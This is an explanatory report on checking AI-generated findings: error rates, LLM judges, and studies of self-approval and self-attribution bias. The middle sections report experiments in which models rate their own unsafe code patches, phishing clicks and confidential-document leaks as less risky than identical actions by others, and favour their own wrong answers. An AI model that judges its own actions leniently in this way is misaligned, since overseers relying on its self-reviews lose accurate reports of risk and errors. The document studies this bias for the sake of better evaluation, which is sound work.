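# Independent verification of AI-generated findings and self-approval bias in automated evaluation

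## What it means to verify an AI system's finding

Verifying an AI system's finding means determining whether it is true, or at least useful, before anyone relies on it. The finding might be that a program contains a security hole, that a string of formulas proves a theorem, or that a molecule binds to its target. AI systems now produce such findings faster than people can check them, and developers increasingly use AI systems for the checking too, sometimes the same system that produced the finding. Having a system check its own findings invites self-approval bias, the tendency of a system to accept its own results too readily.

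When a traveller asks a chatbot for a train that reaches Lyon before noon and the chatbot names the 7:42, that answer is a candidate finding. It becomes an accepted finding when the traveller checks the railway's timetable, sees the train listed and buys a ticket. The chatbot is the generator, and the evaluator is whatever decides whether to accept the claim. Here the evaluator is the traveller with the timetable, but elsewhere it may be a model, a program or an organisation. An evaluator can accept a false claim or reject a genuine one. For example, an old timetable may list a train that the railway has cancelled or omit one that it recently added. Buying the ticket shows only that the traveller accepted the claim, which is genuine only if the 7:42 runs and reaches Lyon before noon.

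A check settles only the question it addresses. A timetable can confirm that there is a 7:42 to Lyon, but not that it is the cheapest way to get there. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) separates the validity of scientific work, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support a claim, from its novelty and significance. A check may also cover only part of validity. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes generated code that runs without error but carries out the wrong algorithm. An evaluator that tests only whether the code runs would accept it.

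### Where checking is easier than producing, and where it is not

Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a completed grid takes a minute or two, because you only have to look for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Researchers call this difference the generator-verifier gap. The conjecture that P differs from NP is a formal version of it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the conjecture is that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

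*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 113 mostly unsolved mathematical problems built around this gap. In many of them, mathematicians can compute a constant to many decimal places but lack an exact formula for it, so a program compares the value of a proposed formula with up to twenty known digits. In others, the answer is an object, such as a denser packing or a matrix of a size nobody has yet built, and a program tests it for every required property. The second check is stronger, because an object that passes has the required properties, while a formula that matches twenty digits is a very good conjecture that still needs a proof. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, two OpenAI models, each found three solutions that settled an open question or beat the best published result.

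Not every gap between checking and producing has this mathematical basis. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the mathematical gap from a factual gap, which resembles recognising a name that one could not recall, and from an aesthetic gap, where a reader can recognise fine prose without being able to write it. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models now gave the new answer to a direct question, but when checking statements they confirmed both the old answer and the new one. So a model can be better at checking than at producing and still accept false statements.

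The gap shrinks or disappears when checking an answer requires the same knowledge or labour as producing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models solve problems and judge solutions on nine benchmarks. Using a model to filter answers helped more in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual recall, where an evaluator that does not know the fact has little basis for judging the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar differences between scientific tasks. A model can check letter by letter whether one DNA sequence is the reverse complement of another. But models that failed to reconstruct the solution to problems about electrical resistor networks also misjudged the candidate solutions.

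Checking an answer is sometimes slower than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes no time to propose but years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many right answers, a generator needs only one and may pick an easy one, while an evaluator has to judge any answer it is given, including borderline cases.

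Checking a scientific paper in this way takes a lot of work, and Ma argues that AI writing has turned this into a problem for science as a whole. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much expertise and labour that many unreliable ones were kept out. AI has made writing easier without making checking comparably easier, and every reader who wants to verify a paper has to repeat the work.

### Error rates and base rates

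An evaluator that gives yes-or-no verdicts can produce four outcomes.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is genuine | True positive | False negative |
| Candidate is not genuine | False positive | True negative |

Sensitivity is the share of genuine candidates that the evaluator accepts. Specificity is the share of non-genuine candidates that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of non-genuine candidates that it accepts, which equals one minus specificity. Precision is the share of accepted findings that are genuine. Someone acting on a list of accepted findings cares mostly about precision. A developer testing an evaluator on cases with known answers usually measures the other rates.

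An evaluator can have a high sensitivity and still have a very high false positive rate. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians spend more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to competition problems, then tested 29 models on the same steps. The weaker models accepted nearly everything. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, work out to a sensitivity of about 98% (the share of correct steps it accepted) and a false positive rate of about 90% (the share of incorrect steps it accepted). Three stronger models, judging their own solutions, generally marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But an evaluator that accepted every step would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the share of steps that the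 model had solved correctly, so the result shows only that the three models did better than accepting everything.

Precision depends on both the evaluator and the base rate, which is the share of genuine findings among all candidates before any check. Bayes' rule gives the relation.

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an AI system reports 10,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which 1% are genuine, and an evaluator has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The evaluator accepts 95 of the 100 genuine candidates and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 accepted findings, about 16%, are genuine.

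Even perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 17% (100 genuine findings among 595), so the false positive rate has to fall. At 90% precision, a list with 95 genuine findings can include only ten or eleven false ones. Out of 9,900, that is a false positive rate near 0.1%.

The table gives the precision of an evaluator with 95% sensitivity under other conditions.

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
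|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

The top row makes an evaluator look best. A test set with equal numbers of genuine and false cases tests the evaluator under that row's conditions, regardless of the proportions it will encounter in use.

Screening for fabricated citations shows the effect. Here, a finding is the claim that a reference in a paper is fabricated. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested thirteen tools they had not built and found false positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. They consider 2% a realistic share of fabricated references at a conference. At that base rate, only about 16% of the flags from the most precise of these tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be correct, and it misses more than half of the fabrications. The most aggressive tools would raise more than 35 flags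 for each fabrication they catch. Kim and colleagues want a person to review every flag because each one accuses a named author.

Base rates also fall as a search goes on. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse a system that generates candidates, verifies them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. Once the easy discoveries are gone, new genuine findings make up a smaller share of the candidates, and a verifier with a fixed false positive rate can start admitting false findings faster than true ones. In the vulnerability example, where the base rate is 1%, this happens at any false positive rate above about 1%. If the base rate drops to 0.1%, the limit drops to about 0.1%.

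The denominators of published error rates need checking because papers can use the same name for different rates. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, and report a "false-positive rate" below 10% for most systems. Their rate is the share of a reviewer's flags that turn out false, which this report calls one minus precision. The two rates can differ greatly. In the vulnerability example, one minus precision is 84% and the false positive rate is 5%.

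Precision is often the easiest rate to measure after the fact, because an expert only has to review accepted findings. *One note in three* (2026) measured it for reported errors in notes written by AI scribes, which are programs that write up medical consultations. A physician reviewed 21 accepted findings mixed with rejected ones, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. That is 95%, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 77% to 99%. The physician also endorsed findings that the original panel had rejected, which precision does not take into account.

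### Separating the evaluator from the generator

How many of the 495 false acceptances a second check catches depends on whether it repeats the first evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a second evaluator with the same error rates reviews the 590 accepted findings. If its mistakes are independent of the first evaluator's, it accepts about 90 of the genuine findings and 25 of the false ones, and precision rises to roughly 78%. If both evaluators err on exactly the same cases, the second accepts all 495 false findings again and precision stays at 16%. Mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases are called correlated errors. A generator and its evaluator can also share them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with AI agents, warns that a flawed lemma would pass undetected if the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it both treat the lemma as true.

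Developers try to break this link in four ways, and the easiest is to use a fresh context. The same model examines the candidate in a new conversation without the work behind it, as if the traveller had opened a new chat and asked whether the 7:42 runs. The earlier reasoning can no longer influence the verdict, but any errors the model learned in training remain.

A different model has had different training, so it may have different gaps. Lu and colleagues found that answers improved more when a model from another family judged them than when a model judged its own. They also found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers the more closely the generator's solutions resembled their own, so differently named models may be less independent than they appear.

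Another kind of check bases its verdict on a program that tests the output, an experiment, or a formal proof that a computer verifies step by step, rather than on a model's opinion. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues on astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 91% of the planted numerical errors, while the same model with similar instructions and no tools caught 79%. An AI reviewer that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Retrieval gave no advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. These checks can also be unreliable. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a simulation that confirms a claim with one set of random numbers but might not confirm it with another.

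A different organisation has its own staff and methods, and often less to gain from a favourable verdict. Kim and colleagues report that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and found 53 with fabricated citations that had passed peer review. But one kind of separation does not guarantee another. An outside firm may run the same model as the developer it audits, and a generator may write the program that tests its own output.

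### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates outputs, either by scoring one against a rubric or by picking the better of two (*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, 2026). An early paper supporting the method, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported that strong models agreed with human preferences about chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

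Much of the appeal of LLM judges is that they cost less than human experts. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical evaluation in which LLM judges took 96% less time than human experts. Older automatic measures need someone to supply a reference answer to compare the output with, and these measures miss qualities such as coherence.

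An 80% agreement rate does not determine a judge's false positive rate. If bad outputs are rare, a judge can agree with experts on most cases and still accept most of the bad ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines nevertheless treat the judge's verdict as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. Calibrating an evaluator means measuring its error rates on cases with known answers and using them to set or correct its verdicts.

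Self-approval bias can arise when a model judges its own output, and the term covers several causes. The model may lack the knowledge needed to avoid an error, and so fail to notice it afterwards. It may be lenient with every answer, including its own, like the weaker models in *Hard2Verify*. It may show self-preference, rating its own outputs above others of equal quality. Training may also contribute. Lu and colleagues found that two families of Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers after training for reasoning. Models trained this way also tend to check themselves while solving (phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs), so the errors that reach a separate self-check may be the ones that already survived an earlier check. A model may also show self-attribution bias, rating the same action more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's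 own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that this effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated.

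## Models judging actions they have just taken

Coding agents often review their own work. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to a program), and the developer then asks, in the same conversation, whether the patch is correct and safe to merge. This follow-up question is easy to build and takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. In their March 2026 paper, *Self-Attribution Bias*, Dipika Khullar, Jack Hopkins, Rowan Wang and Fabien Roger tested how this practice affects a model's judgment by comparing the ratings it gives to the same action when the action appears in different parts of a conversation.

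### How the experiment works

A conversation with a language model consists of turns. The user's turns contain questions and instructions, and the assistant's turns contain the model's responses. Khullar and colleagues put each action in one of three places:

- **Fresh context.** The action appears in a user's turn of a new conversation, usually as a proposal from no particular source. The ratings here are the baseline.
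- **Previous turn.** The action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

In the previous-turn and same-turn formats, the action's position implies that the model took it, and a rating more favourable than the baseline counts as self-attribution bias.

The researchers also varied who had produced the action. In an on-policy test, the model judges what it has just generated. In an off-policy test, it judges a prepared example from another model or a person. The researchers can insert this example into the assistant's turn as if the model had written it, which is called prefilling.

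Most of the evidence comes from code. For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and kept only those that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. Each project's own tests determined whether a patch was correct. For code risk, they planted code comments that steered models towards insecure programming, and kept only the patches in which a model had followed them. The models then rated the risk of each patch or decided whether to approve it.

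Two further datasets cover agents that operate a computer. One has 200 prepared situations, half of them involving scam emails. In the other, a simulated office assistant can leak confidential documents. There were also smaller tests with multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas. The ten models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all released by August 2025. (The paper's list has an eleventh name, GPT-4o, which is missing from its ranking of the models.)

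### Bad work gains the most

The code correctness results are the easiest to interpret, because the tests show which patches work. Khullar and colleagues report them as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

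GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that when comparing a correct patch with an incorrect one, GPT-5 misordered about 1% of pairs in a fresh context, 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format. Ratings rose for both correct and incorrect patches, but more for incorrect ones.

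A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 can mean a large increase in the false positive rate. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold so that the evaluator accepts 95% of the good ones. The false positive rate is then 5% at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 46% at 0.89. If half of all patches are good, the share of accepted patches that are good falls from 95% to 67%. Real ratings may not follow such curves, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

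The code risk test measures false positives more directly because every patch in it was unsafe, so any approval was a mistake. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely.

Some of the largest rating changes came from the computer-use tests. In the office simulation, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as its own act. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports a more typical shift. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

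Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases the bias did weaken with longer reasoning, which they guess is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the situation less on-policy.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The tasks were short and simple, while real agents work through many turns and often summarise earlier ones. The computer-use analysis also leaves out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. Those models may have been the least lenient, so leaving them out could make the bias look larger.

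### Why prepared tests overstate reliability

Developers usually test an evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, but in use an agent judges its own patches. Khullar and colleagues ran such a test by giving GPT-5's patches to Claude Sonnet 4 in the two formats that implied Sonnet had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 in both. When GPT-5 judged its own patches, the AUROC was 0.89 and 0.92. A developer relying on the Sonnet result would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context, and would set the acceptance threshold to match. In the bell-curve example, the developer would expect a false positive rate of 5% and get 37% or 46%.

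Comparing Sonnet with GPT-5 changes both the evaluator and the author, so it proves little on its own. A better test has each model rate patches from all the models. In that test, the inflation was concentrated in models' ratings of their own patches. This counts against the idea that the fresh-context prompt simply leads to harsher ratings, since a harsher prompt should lower the ratings of every model's patches. The result is also relevant to a reader's suggestion on the forum LessWrong that the cause might be seeing the same content twice, since repetition should matter just as much when another model wrote the patch.

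In the same discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, Gabriel Wu, who works on getting models to confess misconduct, asked whether models are lenient towards themselves even without the cue. In a fresh context, they mostly were not. Wu also noticed that almost every model rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the ratings carry much signal. That doubt is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.99. The 0.99 comes from GPT-5's patches alone, so the high starting AUROC and the size of its fall may not hold for other models.

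Prepared tests sometimes reveal the bias, as with the 200 computer situations, none of which the models had produced. But on prepared essays about ethical dilemmas, only three of the ten models were more lenient when the conversation presented the essay as their own. On a ten-point scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted by 0.74 points in its own favour and Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points against itself. A developer relying on that test could misjudge both the size and the direction of the bias.

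One possible reason is that models can sometimes tell when the words in an assistant turn are not theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games when the model consistently chose indie ones. Asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method, and never flagged its own words as inserted. Models also often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything odd. In long coding sessions, some of the recognition came from artefacts of the test, such as hidden formatting tags left by the software.

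Models also process their own text differently even when they aren't asked who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. They gave five chat models one another's answers to the same questions, and each model had its lowest entropy when reading its own. The difference was absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it was larger in bigger models. This could be how a model detects that an action is its own, but the experiments only measured prediction, so a link to lenient ratings is conjecture.

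On-policy tests avoid these problems but are harder to run. Someone has to establish the right verdict for each new output, which is feasible for code with a test suite but laborious for most other work. Wang and colleagues also point out that it is hard to get a model to produce extremely harmful actions naturally, so a developer who wants to know whether an agent would report its own serious misconduct may have to rely on prepared examples.

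### Telling the model who wrote it

If the bias came from knowing who the author is, telling a model who wrote something should produce the bias. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told models that an insecure patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings under the three descriptions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own work. Asvin G. and Lindsey's entropy research offers a possible explanation. They found that models can report, when asked, that someone else supplied the start of their answer, but that this explicit recognition uses a different mechanism from the implicit kind.

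A later experiment with newer models found that labels do affect scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections. Because nobody wrote any new text, the judges could not recognise a writing style. The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels, then showed them again as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own.

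The two results are closer when measured against their scales. A gap of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call a shift of that size small because they compare it with the much larger effect of position. The tasks also differ in that an insecure patch has a flaw an evaluator can find, while there is no correct selection of story elements, so a label can affect the score more.

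Stated authorship also mattered when models reconsidered factual answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then to choose again after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice and 13.1% of the time when they left it visible. The difference disappeared when they said that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma was right about three times in four, so stated authorship may have mattered more here than it would for a patch that the model can inspect. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, Gemma usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it was not simply copying itself.

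### Earlier experiments on self-correction

Researchers doubted self-checking long before agents began approving their own code. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Using the key this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 75.8% to 89.7%.

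GPT-3.5 lost accuracy because it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. This differs from approving one's own work too readily, since a model that approved everything would have kept its original score. The wording of the prompt also affected the result. After one round on the mathematics problems, GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% when asked for "any serious problems", but only to 91.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. All of the models are now several generations old.

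Their experiment could not separate a model that lacks the knowledge to spot an error from one that has it and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

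A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own response rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, and 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which seldom show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Training one model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

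The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. Tsui found that when a user's message contained mistakes the models had made themselves and not corrected, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how often the models had the knowledge to catch an error but did not use it, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, yet extra reasoning did not consistently protect against self-attribution bias, probably because the tasks differed. Tsui let the model continue writing and measured whether it began to correct the error unprompted, while Khullar and colleagues asked models directly for a rating. Reasoning training seems to make models start checking their work more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the checks are strict.

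Training can target how strictly a model judges its own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model with a reward that depended partly on how well its self-assessment agreed with the verifier's. Afterwards, when the model produced 32 proofs of a problem, the one it scored highest was much better than the average. The same verifier supplied the training signal and measured this improvement, so the measurement would miss any errors that the model and verifier share.

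### Starting a fresh conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action, and the transcript needed to understand it, into a new context before asking for a verdict. In their main test, this raised the score from 0.89 to 0.99. It requires processing the material again.

A direct test of reviewing in a fresh session gave a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. The model caught 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session and 28.3% in the original session. The fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms, but on a score combining errors caught and false alarms they led by only 28.6% to 27.1%, which could easily be chance. They clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

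Song excluded one of the three runs of ordinary self-review because most of its reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Including that run makes the fresh session's advantage statistically significant. A larger problem is that Song planted the errors, so even the reviewer in the original session was judging mistakes it had not made. If self-attribution bias occurs mostly when a model judges output it actually generated, this design would miss much of the bias that a fresh session is supposed to remove.

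Claude missed more than 70% of the planted errors in each kind of session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, also reports that a fresh context was not enough. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own arguments. The same model still passed too many flawed proofs when it checked them in a fresh context. The paper gives no error counts, but the developers therefore built a more independent verification stage.

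## Whether models favour their own answers or simply judge badly

A fresh conversation removes the cue that a model wrote the text it is judging, but the model may still recognise its own writing and favour it. Researchers usually test for this self-preference by showing a judge two answers to the same question, one of which it wrote earlier, without the authorship labels that Chae and colleagues used. In early experiments, judges often seemed to favour their own answers unfairly. Later experiments suggest that most of those verdicts were ordinary mistakes that the judge would also have made about another model's answer.

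### Recognising and preferring one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They asked each model which of two summaries it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models about 73% of the time, and it tended to prefer its own.

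Recognition and preference could go together without one causing the other, so the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a few hundred examples of telling their own summaries from others. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as spotting the longer summary, did not explain the pattern. This is decent evidence that teaching a model to recognise its work can make it prefer that work. It is weaker evidence about models without such training, and a model that has just learned to pick its own summary might keep picking it when asked a different question.

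Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity as a simpler cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. The judges scored low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not they had written it themselves. If this is right, a model can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it should also favour other models' answers that read like its own.

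### Are the answers simply better?

A model that prefers its own answer is not biased if that answer is better. This possibility is hard to rule out in experiments on summaries, because no answer key shows which of two summaries is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, which ranged from a tiny Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

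The researchers separated justified from harmful self-preference by looking at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. Much of the self-preference was justified. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, preferred its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

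However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones, which Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

The 86% comes from very little data, since a strong model makes few mistakes. It is also an average that weights all seven opponents equally, including weak ones that can rarely have solved a problem Qwen missed. The rate was 100% against five opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o, which probably supplied the most cases.

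Much of the work developers give to LLM judges has no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead combined the verdicts of three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) into "gold judgments". Their measure is called the DBG score.

DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give the same answers

The subtraction can change whether a model appears to favour its own answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated them. Comparing Qwen's votes only with Llama's, which favoured Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself. The gold judgments are only approximate, matching human annotators on 74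 of 100 pairs, so some votes that look unjustified may be correct.

Small models had the highest DBG scores. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1%. This is consistent with the finding that stronger models are more likely to favour their own answers when those answers are wrong, because the DBG score covers every question and strong models lose to their opponent on fewer of them.

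However, a model could score 41.7% without favouring its own answers. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, and it cannot tell good answers from bad ones. If it picks at random, it gives itself a win rate of 50%, and its DBG score is 42%.

### A control for poor judgment

Harmful self-preference can only occur on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. These are also the questions on which it is least able to judge. A student who couldn't solve a problem may have to guess which of two solutions is right, and will sometimes pick their own for no particular reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often this happens with a control they call the evaluator quality baseline. It works as follows:

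1. Collect the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or outside judges.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer over the reference answer.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost, and have the judge compare those with the same reference answer.
4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the probability in step 2.

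A judge that is just bad at a question should vote for a wrong answer about as often whether it or another model wrote the answer. Only the extra votes for its own wrong answers can count as self-preference. The invented example below uses four questions.

| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
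| 2 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 55% | 5 |

The control reduces this judge's measured harmful self-preference from 60% to 5 percentage points. A paired t-test checks whether this excess could be due to chance. The standard error is about 2.9 points, which gives t = 1.7 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the excess is not significant at the 5% level. If the judge had voted for the other models' wrong answers only 20% of the time, 40 points would have remained.

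Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the three described above that used news summaries, checkable answers and gold judgments. The table gives some of their results.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
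| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model, which had a DBG score of 41.7%, behaves as if it were guessing, voting for a losing answer half the time whether or not it wrote that answer. The control also changes which judges look most biased. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had the third-lowest rate of the eleven judges before the control and the largest excess after it.

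The headline figure of 89.6% in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is the average fall in the self-preference rate after subtracting the control. The final paper's conclusion states that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, and the detailed results reproduce the 89.6% figure when the news summaries are left out. The conference page describes the figure in two other ways. Its lay summary describes true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances, while its abstract describes the surviving examples as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass".

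The other headline figure, that 51% of earlier findings stay significant, is a share of judge-dataset combinations, not of individual verdicts. In the final paper's main table, 28 of 54 combinations have a significant excess.

The average fall of 89.6% is also less dramatic than it sounds. The starting rate includes every vote for the judge's own losing answer, so an unbiased judge that guessed at random would start at 50% and show a fall of 100%. Some falls exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, and these raise the average.

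The control depends on how closely the other models' answers match the judge's in quality. Both must have lost to the same reference, but one may still be better. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models standing in for them had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference.

The match is least convincing for news summaries, the task that started the debate. GPT-4's stand-ins for that task were newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. They may have written better summaries than GPT-4 even when they lost to the reference, which would explain why GPT-4 preferred theirs. The result also does not account for the findings of the fine-tuning experiment, which changed the models themselves.

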